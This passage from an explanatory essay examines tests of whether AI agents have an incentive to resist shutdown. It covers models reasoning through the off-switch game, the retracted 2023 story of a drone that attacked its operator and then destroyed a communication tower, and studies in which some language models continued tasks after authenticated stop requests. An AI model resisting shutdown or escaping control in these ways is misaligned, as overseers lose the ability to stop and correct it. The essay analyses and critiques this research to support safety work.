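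No model met the standard in the pilot, because the rules required an explicit remark that the content of the goal didn't matter. All eight models derived the loss, and five derived the incentive. The other three objected that the premises put the override outside the agent's control. Clark then reworded that premise, changed how the second step was scored and ran ten trials per model. Six of the eight models reached all three conclusions in most of their answers. The models derived the loss in 76 of the 79 answers received and the incentive in 60.

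Several things weaken the result. A single unblinded AI model scored the answers, and a more generous reading of hedged sentences would have raised the count from six models to eight. A length limit cut off 17 answers. Eleven answers used terms from the literature, such as "corrigible", so some models may have been recalling the argument as well as deriving it.

For the off-switch game, the main gap is that no model was given, for comparison, a version in which the agent was unsure of its objective and could learn from being stopped. Every model reasoned about an agent whose objective was settled by assumption. Deriving an incentive for an imaginary agent also differs from acting on one. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges this and says that the test establishes nothing about what any deployed system wants.

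### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon defying an abort order comes from a talk at a London conference in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone whose mission was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. Willison (2023) quoted a summary by the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, that called the event a simulated test. In the story, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferable, so it treated the operator's refusals as interference and attacked the operator. In PolitiFact's account of the rest of the story, further training taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it destroyed the communication tower instead.

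No such test took place. On 2 June the society added a notice, reproduced in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson separately said the service had conducted no such simulations.

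So the story provides no data, and its value depends on its assumptions. The drone scores points for destroyed sites and none for obeying, which gives it the same incentive as the coffee robot. The attack on the tower shows why forbidding one way of escaping control may leave others open, as with the munition's detour behind the ridge. But the plot works only if the drone treats silence as permission. If the drone needed a positive order to fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower would end its attacks. If it could fire after a refusal, it would have no need to attack the operator or the tower.

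### Why these studies do not measure the incentive to defer

In the studies of language models, some models carried on with a task after a clear and authenticated request to stop, and how often they did so depended heavily on the model, the task and the wording. A developer can use such tests to find bad combinations of these before releasing a system. The incentive to defer, Δ, is harder to measure because it depends on the agent's beliefs about its action and about the human, which none of the shutdown tests measured. When a model stops, it may have taken the request as evidence that the work is unwanted, or it may have learned in training to obey such requests. The off-switch game concerns only the first explanation, and counting how often models stop can't distinguish it from the second.

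The figures are also poor forecasts of how weapons would behave. None of these experiments tested a fielded weapon, and Qwen's non-compliance rate was 0.9 per cent in one set of software tasks and 11.7 per cent in another, so there is little basis for applying either number to a munition.

A direct test could start from Laidlaw and colleagues' game. Researchers could add an off switch and let the assistant build at once, propose a change and wait, or disable the switch. They could then train some assistants on a wide range of houses and others on a narrow one, vary how often the builder makes mistakes, and compare the assistants' choices with the theory's predictions. With language models, they could keep the task and the stop request the same and vary only how clearly the brief explains what the user wants. Either experiment would also have to check that the uncertainty survives training.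 According to *The Veto Variable*, no current experiment isolates this.
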